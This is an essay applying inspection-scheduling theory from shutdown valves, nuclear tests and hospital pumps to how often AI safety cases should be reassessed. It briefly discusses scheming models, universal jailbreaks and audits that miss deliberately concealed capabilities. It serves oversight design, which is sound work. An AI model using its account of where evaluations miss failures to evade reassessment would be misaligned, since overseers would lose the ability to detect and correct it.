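# Inspection Scheduling Theory and the Timing of AI Safety Reassessments

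## Why the timing of AI safety reviews is an inspection problem

Inspection scheduling theory is a branch of reliability engineering that engineers use to decide how often to inspect equipment that can break, or begin to break, without anyone noticing. Inspecting too often wastes money, but the longer the gap between inspections, the longer a fault can do damage unnoticed. Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now face a similar question about how soon a model must be reassessed after it passes a safety assessment and goes into use.

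The assessment supports a safety argument, which is a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Engineers call the argument a safety case when it is written out in full, with claims split into sub-claims and evidence attached to each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended the format for AI governance but left open when and how developers should update a case after deployment. Six outside reviewers encountered the same gap when they examined Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they recommended that reviewers obtain a justified period of validity for any such case. They also pointed out that the developer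 is actively working to add many of the capabilities whose absence the argument relies on. These changes are intended, unlike the cracks that railways inspect for.

### How a safety argument goes out of date

A reassessment is a check of whether the safety argument still holds. Between checks, the argument can become false because the model, its tools, its users, or the world around it changes.

A safety review can go out of date when the model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists updates, retraining, refreshed data, new tools and new scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and directs its work) as changes that can invalidate earlier evidence. When one company uses a model that another runs, the provider may decide when these changes happen. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) gives an example from fairness auditing, in which language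 models screened start-up pitches. The models gave more investment to founders from elite universities in all sixteen test runs, but the size of this premium changed over time. The model still offered under its original name kept about four fifths of the original premium. Successor models showed premiums of other sizes, and in one case the premium came from the decision to fund rather than the amount. A regulator relying on the first figure would have been using a measurement of a product that was no longer on sale.

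The way people use a model can also change while the model stays the same. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years and lose the independent judgment against which the engine was first evaluated. If the safety argument depended on those underwriters catching errors, it no longer holds.

For changes in the world, the standard worry is a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on nearly any request and that people can share. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates one for an imaginary AI assistant. After the jailbreak appears, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because a novice needs a long time to carry out an attack. The developer has promised to correct dangerous deployments within one month, which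 is soon enough in this simulation. But the parameters are only examples, the paper calls the one-month figure arbitrary, and one month would be too long for any attack that takes days.

Srivastava and Sah add a complication with no real counterpart in inspecting a worn bearing. The evidence that a system is safe may become outdated even if the system is as safe as it ever was, because the users, the market or the regulations no longer match those the evidence described. A safety reassessment therefore examines whether the belief that the system is safe is still supported, while a machinery inspector examines the machine itself.

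### The parts of an inspection model

Inspection models have nearly the same components, though their mathematics differs greatly. The table lists these components for a car's brakes and for an AI safety argument. The right-hand column is an analogy.

| Part of the model | A car's brakes | An AI safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| A state that can worsen unseen | Thickness of the brake pads | Whether the argument still holds |
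| An inspection, with its cost | A mechanic's time | A reassessment: evaluators, computing power, staff attention |
| Detection probability | Chance that the mechanic spots a worn pad | Chance that the tests reveal a dangerous capability or broken safeguard that is present |
| A repair | New pads | Better safeguards, retraining, restricted access, withdrawal |
| A loss that grows while the problem goes unnoticed | Every trip on bad brakes | Every week of use on a false argument |

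Time-based inspection follows intervals that the owner sets in advance, in months or miles, like a car's annual service. In condition-based inspection, the timing depends on measurements. For example, a mechanic who finds the brake pads half worn asks to see the car again in six months, but one who finds them nearly gone replaces them immediately. An event-triggered check follows a defined event, such as a warning light or a collision for a car, or a new release or an alarm for an AI system. A hidden failure, such as a slack handbrake on a car that is only ever parked on flat ground, goes unnoticed until someone tests for it.

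The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the brakes fail, given that they have not failed yet. It rises as the pads thin. Engineers assume that fitting new pads makes the brakes as good as new, so the process starts over, and they call this assumption renewal. Deterioration is stationary if its statistical pattern does not change with the date. Pads wear this year much as they wore five years ago, so a garage can use old records to set inspection intervals.

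Two of these ideas fit AI poorly. Renewal assumes that a repair restores a known starting condition, but an AI model is usually replaced by a different, more capable model with its own faults. A repair also doesn't always reach the damage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that suspending a coding agent stops it from writing more code but does not affect code already in shipped products.

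Stationarity, the assumption that failure patterns stay the same over time, is harder to give up. Engineers estimate a hazard rate from records of past failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that catastrophic AI failures have not happened and that near misses have left little documentation, so nobody can test a risk model against outcomes in the usual way. Even good records would describe failures of earlier models, whose hazard rates may differ from those of current ones.

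Many textbook models start by assuming a detection probability of one, meaning that an inspection finds every defect present, and relax the assumption later. For AI, this assumption is unreasonable even as a starting point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the most basic audit they would accept cannot find capabilities that only sophisticated prompting and tooling bring out, or anything that the company intentionally conceals.

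### Sixty years of inspection theory

In the 1950s, industry began to service machines before they broke instead of repairing them afterward. The mathematics followed in the early 1960s. In 1963, Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan worked out when to check a system whose failure only a check can reveal. Work from that decade also supplied the models of replacement at a fixed age or a fixed interval that textbooks still teach. From 1976, A. H. Christer developed the delay-time model, which is based on the time between when a defect becomes detectable and when it causes a failure. According to *Maintenance Optimization* (Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen, 2007), practice shifted from overhauls at fixed intervals in the 1960s toward condition monitoring from the 1970s on. The theory is mature, but it has been applied less than its age suggests. In *A review on maintenance optimization*,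 de Jonge and Scarf examined more than two hundred papers from 2001 to 2018 and found only a small number that applied their model to a real case.

### How far anyone has applied the theory to AI

No published study appears to have used an inspection model to calculate how often a frontier AI safety argument should be reassessed, so applying the theory to these arguments is, for now, reasoning by analogy.

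In the closest work, *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in fourteen batches, roughly one every two weeks. Zhang and Esposito assume that the agent's reliability drifts and can't be observed directly, so the firm's uncertainty about it grows with time since the last batch. They take a square-root rule for the best interval between evaluations from the literature on control charts, which factories use to detect when a production process is going wrong. The interval is shorter when drift is faster or failures cost more, and longer when evaluation costs more.

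They did not compute that interval because they had no figures for the cost of a batch or the loss from an unreliable agent. Instead, they estimated how long a reading stays useful. After about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether there had been a change as large as the biggest one it had seen around a software release. The 95% range for this estimate is wide, from one to 21 weeks. The estimate also assumes gradual drift, but the agent's main score moved in a few steps, including a jump in late May that the firm's change log does not explain.

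In the Zara results, the two main reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 by which the agent improved over the whole period. A firm that copied the method and relied on raw scores could easily mistake a stricter reviewer for a worse agent. Zhang and Esposito also prove that, in their model, evaluation has no value if repair cannot respond to what it finds. Frontier safety is a very different setting, because the harms that assessments look for are rare and evaluators have to infer them from proxies, whereas botched interviews are common and visible on a recording.

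Other papers have each used one piece of the theory. *The Verification Tax* (2026) gives test results a "half-life", defined as the change in a model's calibration error that a user can tolerate, divided by the rate at which that error drifts. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Under assumed drift rates, the half-life is two months for medical AI and 17 hours for financial trading. Srivastava and Sah want re-certification to be timed by the measured decay of the evidence instead of the calendar. Their decay curve is illustrative and not based on data, and they concede that real evidence often expires in jumps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes something stationary models lack, a hazard rate that depends on an AI system's capability, but applies it to how fast to develop AI rather than when to review it.

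Explicit use of inspection theory has gone furthest in scheduling checks within a single task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) cites inspection models for railway track and drainage systems, calls the analogy clear, and applies it to how often a person should confirm the steps of an AI agent's task. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines inspection schedules for the stages of a long chain of reasoning. Neither paper addresses the timing of safety reviews, which are months apart.

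### Cost and timing as live questions

People who design AI assessments are meanwhile arguing about the same quantities, mostly without the engineers' vocabulary. In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025, and EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. According to Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a proportionate test must yield enough information about the risk, there must be no less burdensome test that is equally informative, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

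Mougan and colleagues consider a criminal who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. A cheap test, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even then is unlikely to find unknown flaws, while a pass reveals little. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up, and CyberGym is the broadest and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test and moving to more expensive ones only if the result is unclear or worrying. This trade-off between cost and detection probability is familiar in inspection engineering. It also affects timing, though they do not say so. A cheap test can be repeated often as long as models fail it, but once they pass, only the expensive tests are left. The cost of an inspection therefore rises with the system's capability, whereas it is constant in simple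 inspection models. Mougan and colleagues regard how to weigh information against burden as an open problem.

Brundage and colleagues put rough prices on whole audits, with "very high uncertainty" attached. The basic kind, lasting from a few weeks to a few months and relying heavily on the company's own statements, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit that rests mainly on direct evidence, gathered over months, might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access several million a year. They also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Taken together, the two estimates rule out the obvious remedy of simply repeating the full audit whenever it goes stale. Brundage and colleagues propose to split the work by speed of change:

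- a deep assessment once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture;
- a review after each major event, such as a training run, a release or an incident;
- continuous automated monitoring for the behavior and configuration of the live system.

Reviews take staff time as well as money. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that frequent audits occupy safety and engineering staff with interviews, document requests and follow-up. The simplest inspection models leave out the possibility that an inspection delays repairs elsewhere. Long visits do not remove the timing problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case in which the evaluation organization METR placed one evaluator inside Anthropic for three weeks, and observes that once any such assessment ends, material changes go unexamined until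 the next.

There is no agreement on what should determine when to reassess an AI system. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR counted nine company safety policies out of twelve that addressed how often to evaluate. Jackson and colleagues convened a workshop of 22 experts, who reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model. The experts generally preferred substantive triggers, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, to a fixed calendar alone, because they thought a calendar would be too slow in periods of rapid change and wasteful in quiet ones. But triggers depend on somebody noticing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down a company for tying later assessments to meaningful new capabilities, because by the time anyone notices a jump in capability, it may already be larger than the safeguards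 can handle. Brundage and colleagues also report no consensus on how large a change in capability should void a certificate.

One option is to combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by changes to the system. The safety argument for a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is valid for three months and covers only a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes sooner, the agent may still propose code but may not merge it into the product until it passes the evaluation again.

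## Silent safety devices: balancing test cost against undetected failure

A chemical plant's emergency shutdown valve may stand open for years, because it only has to close in an emergency, such as a dangerous rise in pressure. If it sticks open, the plant runs as before, so nobody notices the failure. Hidden failures like this pose the simplest problem in inspection theory, because the only decision is how often to test.

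Engineers call the check a proof test. They make the valve close, or send a false high-pressure signal to an alarm, and repair whatever does not respond. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants such as refineries.

### How long a failure stays hidden

Suppose that a valve has a constant hazard rate L and that engineers test it every T years. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), derive how long a failure stays hidden. The chance that the valve fails between two tests is about LT. The failure is equally likely to happen at any moment in the interval, so on average it happens halfway through and stays hidden for T/2. The expected hidden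 time per interval is therefore LT × T/2. Dividing by the length of the interval, T, gives the fraction of time for which the valve is broken and nobody knows:

hidden fraction ≈ LT/2

The approximation is good as long as LT is below about 0.1.

*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses made-up failure rates. In the example, a valve fails 0.016 times a year, and the plant can test it fully only every four years, when production stops. The hidden fraction, the average share of time the valve has failed without anyone knowing, is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032, or about 12 days a year.

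IEC 61508 calls this number the "average probability of failure on demand". The timing of emergencies doesn't depend on the test schedule, so the share of time the valve is broken is also the chance that it is broken when an emergency comes. The standard sorts safety functions by this probability into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.01 up to 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. HSE's valve, taken alone, would fall in SIL 1.

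The chance that the valve is broken rises steadily between tests, from near zero just after one test to about LT, twice the average, just before the next.

The formula also depends on emergencies being much rarer than tests. HSE's rule of thumb is that the yearly number of emergencies multiplied by the test interval in years should be far below one. Otherwise an emergency will probably expose the broken valve before a test does. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) describe how IEC 61511 separates such low-demand functions from high-demand and continuous ones. This condition weakens any analogy with AI. Some AI safeguards, such as a procedure for withdrawing a model in a crisis, are rarely needed, like the shutdown valve. But people try to get past a popular model's misuse filters every day, so harm can begin as soon as a filter fails.

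### The square-root rule

To choose T, the plant also needs to know the cost of a test, c, and the loss rate, d, which is the expected loss per year while the device is broken and nobody knows. *Shock model*, a short treatment of proof testing, calculates d by multiplying the cost of an accident by the frequency of emergencies. If a gas leak happens once in 20 years on average, and an uncontrolled leak would cost $100 million, then d is $5 million a year.

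Testing costs c/T a year. Hidden failures cost d multiplied by the hidden fraction. The total cost per year is

C(T) = c/T + dLT/2

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + dL/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(Ld))

At this interval the plant spends exactly as much on tests as it expects to lose through hidden failures. Because the formula takes a square root, the interval changes more slowly than its inputs. It halves if the device becomes four times as likely to fail or a failure becomes four times as costly, and doubles if tests become four times as expensive.

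This is a special case of Barlow and Proschan's inspection model. As Mazzuchi and colleagues present it, the model allows any sequence of inspection times and any pattern of failure. Equal intervals are best when the hazard rate is constant, because a valve that has just passed its test is as likely to fail over the next interval whatever its age. Equal intervals are no longer best when the hazard rate keeps rising, as it may when AI capabilities grow.

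### The same rule with invented numbers for AI

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a full reassessment of a model's safety argument costs $2 million, and the argument becomes false at a rate of 0.5 a year, or once every two years on average. The expected loss is $40 million a year while the argument is false and nobody knows. The interval between reassessments is then T = √(2 × 2/(0.5 × 40)) = √0.2, or 0.447 years, about 5.4 months. Quadrupling the loss rate to $160 million a year would halve the interval to 2.7 months.

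| Interval between reassessments | Reassessments, $ million a year | Expected loss, $ million a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24.0 | 0.8 | 24.8 |
| 2.7 months | 8.9 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 5.4 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 10.7 months | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Total cost changes little near the best interval. An interval twice or half the best length raises it by only 25%. In general, an interval that is wrong by a factor k gives a total cost of (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum. This helps developers who have to guess the inputs. Misjudging the loss rate by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total cost by the same 25%.

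The errors could be much larger for AI, because a developer with no record of catastrophes to draw on could easily misjudge the loss rate by a factor of 100. The interval would then be wrong by a factor of 10, and the total cost would be about five times the minimum.

The flat cost curve also obscures who bears the cost. Intervals of 2.7 and 10.7 months have the same total cost, but at 2.7 months most of it is evaluation fees paid by the developer, while at 10.7 months about 80% is expected harm, some of which would fall on other people. A developer that counted only a quarter of the expected harm would calculate 10.7 months as its best interval.

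With these numbers, the argument has a 20% chance of being false by the next reassessment, even at the best interval. The rule allows this much risk because it is based only on average losses. By that measure, a steady loss of $40 million a year is equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $40 billion disaster, although many people would not consider them equal.

Correcting a problem takes time too. The formulas in IEC 61508 add the average repair time to the time a failure stays hidden, and HSE leaves repair time out only because a valve repair is short compared with four years. If a developer needed a month to fix a broken safeguard and kept the model in service meanwhile, the invented example would cost another $1.7 million a year. More frequent reassessment would not reduce this amount, since the delay begins only after someone finds the problem.

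### When a test misses the failure

So far, every test has found every failure. Suppose instead that each test finds an existing failure with probability r, and that one miss makes the next no more or less likely. The first test comes T/2 after the failure on average. The average number of tests needed to find the failure is 1/r, so there are 1/r − 1 further tests after the first, each adding a full interval. The average hidden time becomes

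T/2 + T(1/r − 1) = T(1/r − 1/2)

When r is 1, this is T/2, as before. When r is 0.5, meaning the test misses half of all failures, it is 1.5T. The time triples rather than doubles because each miss adds a whole interval, while the wait before the first test averages only half of one.

In the invented AI example, a detection probability of 0.5 shortens the best interval from 5.4 months to 3.1 and raises the lowest total cost from $8.9 million a year to $15.5 million. A perfect reassessment costing $6 million and carried out every 9.3 months would have the same total cost as the unreliable one at $2 million every 3.1 months. The perfect test would therefore be the better choice if it cost less than $6 million.

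Testing more often works here only because the misses are independent, as when an evaluator tries a random sample of prompts each time and sometimes misses the failure by chance. Many misses are not independent. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why a plant's tests can leave some failures unrevealed. Testing would destroy some components, such as the canisters of powder that suppress explosions. Others can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or can't be tested without exposing workers to toxic material. Some failure modes have no direct test. Repeating the procedure will not reveal these failures, because every repetition leaves out the same checks.

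Between the full tests of HSE's valve every four years, the plant can partly close the valve every three months without stopping production. This partial test reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid (the electrical part that triggers closure), which together account for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year. It cannot reveal a valve that closes but still leaks, or various unknown faults. The partial tests cut the hidden fraction from 0.032 to 0.015. Hourly partial tests would only lower it to 0.014, because the remaining faults can be found only by the full test at the four-yearly shutdown.

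IEC 61508 accounts for imperfect tests through proof test coverage, the share of dangerous hidden failures that a test can reveal. The rest remain until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition, which usually happens much less often than testing. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a practical guide from an industry group, gives the example of a system of pressure sensors, electronics and valves that engineers test every year. With perfect tests, the system reduces risk by a factor of 717. With realistic coverage, including 85% for the valves because their test does not check for internal leaks, the factor drops to 295. Both figures lie within the SIL 2 band, so a manager who looked only at the level would not see that the factor had fallen by more than half.

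An 85% success rate can mean that each test independently has an 85% chance of finding any failure, or that the test always finds 85% of failures and never the other 15%. Suppose engineers test a device once a year and restore it to new every ten years. A failure then stays hidden for an average of about eight months in the first case and 14 months in the second. Monthly testing reduces these averages to three weeks and a little over nine months.

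AI evaluations probably have both kinds of miss, though nobody has measured the proportion of each. If only sophisticated prompting brings out a capability, simple prompts will miss it every time. Testing every month instead of every six months would then cost six times as much and reveal little more. Engineers address this by scheduling a different, deeper test alongside the frequent one, as HSE's plant does at its shutdown.

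### Tests that cause faults

Tests can also create the danger they look for. Kim and colleagues list four ways this happens in nuclear plants:

- a test can trip the reactor, forcing a sudden shutdown that calls on other safety systems;
- it can wear out the equipment;
- staff can leave a component in the wrong position afterward;
- the component may be unavailable during the test.

*Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* presents a model in which an inspector may overlook a broken safety system or accidentally leave a working one broken. The second mistake limits how much testing is worthwhile, even if tests cost nothing.

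Kim and colleagues calculated such a limit for the main steam isolation valves of boiling water reactors, which close to keep radioactive coolant inside the containment. In data from 30 reactors in 1985, tests of these valves caused three of the nine reactor upsets in the relevant category. They compared the accident risk from such upsets with the risk from valve failures that stay hidden between tests. The two risks were equal at an interval of 54 days, which is also where their sum is lowest, so testing more often than that makes the plant less safe. This is the square-root rule applied to accident risk instead of money. The standard interval was 91 days, but one plant was testing every two weeks.

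They also concluded that extending the standard interval to 150 days would increase risk only marginally. By their figures, the combined risk would rise from 0.70 to 0.96 core-damage accidents per million years of operation, which is tiny in absolute terms but a 38% increase. The estimate also rests on three events and on the assumption that every plant tested quarterly, which they knew was false for at least one.

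The best test interval is harder to determine when testing wears out the equipment. Plants typically test their emergency diesel generators every month, and each start strains the engine. Using wear rates from earlier reliability studies, Kim and colleagues estimated that monthly tests do more good than harm for about five years after an overhaul. Quarterly tests do so for about 28 years, but the total risk at the end of that period is three times the total risk after five years of monthly tests. The better schedule therefore depends on how often the plant overhauls its generators. Later in 1992, NRC staff finished a broader review of the tests that plants run during operation. The staff found most of the tests important but concluded that changes could improve safety and reduce wear.

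Testing does not wear out software, so this part of the analogy with AI is weak, but the part about human error is stronger. An evaluator may switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them, then forget to switch them back on. Test questions can also leak into the training data for later models, which makes the next reassessment less likely to find a problem. This damages the test rather than the system, and standard models of wear do not include it.

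### How plants set and extend their intervals

The square-root rule requires putting a price on an accident, which may include deaths. Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, says that stating safety costs explicitly is controversial and describes an approach that avoids it. The plant starts from a target for the probability of failure on demand and chooses the longest test interval that meets it. For a single device, LT/2 must not exceed the target. HSE's valve would need a full test every 15 months to bring its probability of failure on demand down to 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2.

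This method ignores the cost of testing. It also makes the interval more sensitive to the failure rate. Doubling the failure rate halves the interval, whereas under the square-root rule it shortens the interval by only about 30%. In the invented AI example, a target of 0.01 would require a reassessment every two weeks, at a cost of about $50 million a year. A developer facing that cost would do better to look for cheaper tests or a safety argument that fails less often.

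In 1983, the owners of American nuclear reactors built by Westinghouse asked the NRC to let them switch from monthly to quarterly tests of the instrument channels that trigger an emergency shutdown. They also asked for more time to test and repair a channel. According to the estimates in NRC's *Issue 112*, the changes would make the shutdown system slightly less reliable, adding 5 core meltdowns per 100 million years of reactor operation. But fewer tests would mean fewer accidental shutdowns, which would prevent 7 meltdowns over the same period. The NRC treated the very small expected gain in safety as no real change.

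The savings were much larger. Testing the channels took 3,120 hours of work per reactor each year, and the change would save about two thirds of that, roughly one full-time job. The NRC estimated the total savings at $160 million over the remaining life of 61 reactors, and it accepted the proposal with limitations in 1985. The meltdown figures came from the owners' risk analysis rather than from accident counts, so the decision depended on the accuracy of that analysis.

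Plants can also use their own failure records to adjust test intervals. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) sets out rules for Norwegian oil and gas installations. A plant may consider doubling a test interval if the observed failure rate is less than half the rate assumed in the design and its whole 90% confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. If the observed rate is more than twice the assumed rate and its whole confidence interval lies above the assumed rate, the plant must halve the test interval. No test interval may exceed 36 months.

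In Hauge and Lundteigen's example, a plant with 800 smoke detectors expects 11 hidden failures in two years but finds two. The observed failure rate is less than a fifth of the assumed one, and even the upper end of the confidence interval is well below it, so the plant may consider testing the detectors half as often. Hauge and Lundteigen also want someone to check that the tests could reveal all the failures, since a poor test makes equipment look reliable. They recommend finding and removing the cause, instead of testing more often, if several devices fail for the same reason, such as a repeated calibration error.

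Vatn's procedure is more gradual. Engineers start with failure rates from industry databases and combine them with the plant's own records every few years. At each update, they give the older evidence a weight of 0.9 because equipment and practices change. They then plan with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the failure rate.

These methods depend on having many similar devices. Eight hundred detectors accumulate 1,600 years of operation in two years, while an AI developer may have one flagship model and one safety argument for it. The invented example assumed a failure rate of 0.5 a year. At that rate, the Norwegian rule for equipment with no recorded failures would require 4.6 years without a failure, with the model and its use largely unchanged, before the developer could consider doubling the interval.

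## Hospital infusion pumps: the delay-time model

An infusion pump feeds drugs or fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. If one stops in intensive care, somebody soon notices, whereas a stuck shutdown valve can go unnoticed for years. Hospitals inspect their pumps to prevent failures, since a technician may find a worn part before it stops the pump. The question is how often technicians must inspect the pumps to catch most defects in time.

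This question can be answered with Christer's delay-time model. He first used the idea for building maintenance, and in 1984 he and W. M. Waller applied it to industrial machinery.

### From defect to failure

The model divides the life of a part into two stages. The part works normally until it develops a detectable defect, and then it keeps working with the defect until it fails. The delay time is the length of the second stage, when an inspection could find the defect before the part fails.

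*Delay Time Modelling*, a textbook chapter by Wang, one of Christer's collaborators, gives the example of a car exhaust. Drivers do not normally look under the car, so they get almost no warning before a support bracket rusts through, and the delay time is near zero. A mechanic could see the rust weeks or months earlier, so the delay time is weeks or months if a mechanic checks the car. The delay time therefore depends on the method of inspection as well as on the part, and a better method lengthens it.

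An inspection can prevent a failure only if it takes place during the delay time. If a bearing starts to run hot on day 100 and seizes on day 140, technicians who inspect every 30 days will find the defect on day 120. Those who inspect every 90 days will find nothing wrong on day 90, and the bearing will already have seized when they return on day 180. In Christer's model, the delay time can vary from one defect to the next, unlike the fixed warning period that airlines use.

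### How many failures slip through

Suppose defects arise in a machine at a constant rate λ and technicians inspect it every T days. We assume for now that each inspection finds every defect present and that technicians repair these defects immediately. Let F(h) be the probability that a delay time is at most h days.

A defect that arises u days after an inspection has T − u days to go until the next one. It causes a failure first if its delay time is shorter than that, which has probability F(T − u). During a short time du, an average of λdu defects arise, and λF(T − u)du of them will become failures before the next inspection. Adding these up over the whole interval gives N(T), the expected number of failures between two inspections:

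N(T) = λ∫₀ᵀ F(T − u) du = λ∫₀ᵀ F(h) dh

The two integrals are equal because the time left, h = T − u, also takes every value from 0 to T.

If each failure stops the machine for a time m and each inspection stops it for a time s, the average downtime per unit of time is

D(T) = (mN(T) + s)/(T + s)

The cost per unit of time has a similar form. Let c be the cost of an inspection, K the cost of a failure and R the cost of repairing a defect found in time. Of the λT defects that arise in an interval, N(T) become failures and technicians find the rest, so

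C(T) = (c + KN(T) + R(λT − N(T)))/T

In one of Wang's examples, two defects arise in a plant each day, and each takes 33 days on average to cause a failure. A failure and an inspection each stop the plant for 30 minutes. Without inspections, the plant would lose an hour a day. Weekly inspections that found every defect present would catch about 12.6 of the 14 defects that arise each week and cut the loss to about 10 minutes a day. Wang assumes that an inspection finds only 70% of the defects present, which raises the loss to about 14 minutes a day, and he recommends inspecting weekly.

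The integral has a simple solution if a defective part is equally likely to fail on any day, however long it has had the defect. Delay times then follow an exponential distribution. If their average is M, the share of defects that become failures is

b(T) = N(T)/(λT) = 1 − (M/T)(1 − e^(−T/M))

When T is much shorter than M, this share is close to T/(2M), and the interval with the lowest cost is approximately

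T ≈ √(2cM/(λ(K − R)))

This is the same square-root rule as for shutdown valves, with (K − R)/M in place of the loss rate d. A part that gives four times as much warning needs inspecting half as often.

### The pumps at Hope Hospital

In *Estimating the delay-time distribution of faults in repairable machinery from failure data* (1992), Rose Baker and Wang tested the model on maintenance history cards for infusion pumps at Hope Hospital in Salford, England. Technicians had filled in the cards for their own use, noting breakdowns, repairs and inspection results.

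The study covered 105 volumetric pumps and 35 peristaltic pumps, which push fluid along a flexible tube by squeezing it. The volumetric pumps failed most often because of the pressure transducer, a sensor that turns pressure into an electrical signal. The most common cause of failure in the peristaltic pumps was the battery.

Baker and Wang fitted four combinations of distributions to the records of each part. For both parts, the best combination had exponential delay times and a Weibull distribution for the time until a defect appears. The probability that a defect has appeared by day u is then 1 − exp(−(αu)^η). Because η is above 1 for both, the chance of a new defect rises as the part ages.

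The hospital had no cost records, so its staff estimated the costs for Wang, who calculated the best intervals numerically. The averages in days and the shares of defects in this table follow from his fitted values.

| | Volumetric pump | Peristaltic pump |
|---|---|---|
| Part studied | Pressure transducer | Battery |
| Weibull parameters | α = 0.0017 per day, η = 1.42 | α = 0.0007 per day, η = 2.41 |
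| Average time until a defect appears | About 535 days | About 1,270 days |
| Failure rate once defective | 0.0174 per day | 0.0093 per day |
| Average delay time | About 57 days | About 108 days |
| Cost of an inspection | £15 | £15 |
| Cost of repairing a defect found in time | £50 | £70 |
| Cost of a failure | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| Best interval | About 30 days | About 70 days |
| Share of defects that become failures at the best interval | About 22% | About 27% |
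| Share at six months | About 70% | About 52% |

The hospital was inspecting both kinds of pump every six months, and Wang concludes that it should have inspected both more often.

The shares in the last two rows are approximations, because the formula for b(T) assumes that defects arrive evenly. For the volumetric pump, b(30) = 1 − (57/30)(1 − e^(−30/57)), or about 0.22. At six months, the share is about 0.70. The assumption is reasonable for a part that develops a defect every year and a half, though it is less accurate over six months than over one month. By the same approximation, transducer inspections, repairs and failures together cost about £500 a year per pump with monthly inspections, and more than £900 with six-monthly ones.

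The result for the volumetric pumps is weaker than it looks. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Condition Monitoring Inspection Using the Delay-Time Concept* (Wang, 1992), compared the fitted models with the actual breakdown times. The battery model passed this check, but the transducer model failed badly even though it was the best of four combinations. Its chi-squared statistic was 72.5, where a good fit would give about 8. Wang suspected the data, because the manufacturer had replaced a batch of transducers with a newer version and some of those recorded as working may already have failed. His later chapter gives the 30-day interval without this caveat.

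The records contain 80 transducer breakdowns and 20 defects found at inspections, so four out of five defects ended in failure. The inspections may have been too far apart, or the defects may have given too little warning for any affordable schedule to catch them. At Wang's costs, transducer inspections would stop paying for themselves if the average delay time fell below about four days, because a technician would so rarely arrive between the defect's appearance and the failure. Deciding between the two explanations requires an estimate of the delay times, which the counts alone don't provide.

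### Estimating delay times from records

Nobody sees a defect begin, so the records never contain a delay time, but they do limit what it could have been. Suppose a pump passes a reliable inspection on day 180 and breaks down on day 200. The defect arose between those days, so the delay time was less than 20 days. If the pump instead keeps running and a technician finds a defect on day 360, the defect arose after day 180 and would not have caused a failure before day 360.

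Each event in a pump's history has a probability that depends on the two distributions. Baker and Wang multiplied these probabilities and used a computer to search for the parameters that made the whole record most likely, a method called maximum likelihood. They first tested the method on simulated pumps with known parameters, and it recovered those parameters well.

Inspections that found nothing were essential to this method because each one gives a date when the part was still sound. For the transducers, 323 inspections found nothing and 20 found a defect.

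The method provides little information about long delay times. If technicians inspect every six months and repair whatever they find, no defect they can recognize lasts much longer than that. The records then show that some delay times exceed six months, but not by how much. Wang's thesis warns that considering a much longer inspection interval would mean extrapolating beyond the data.

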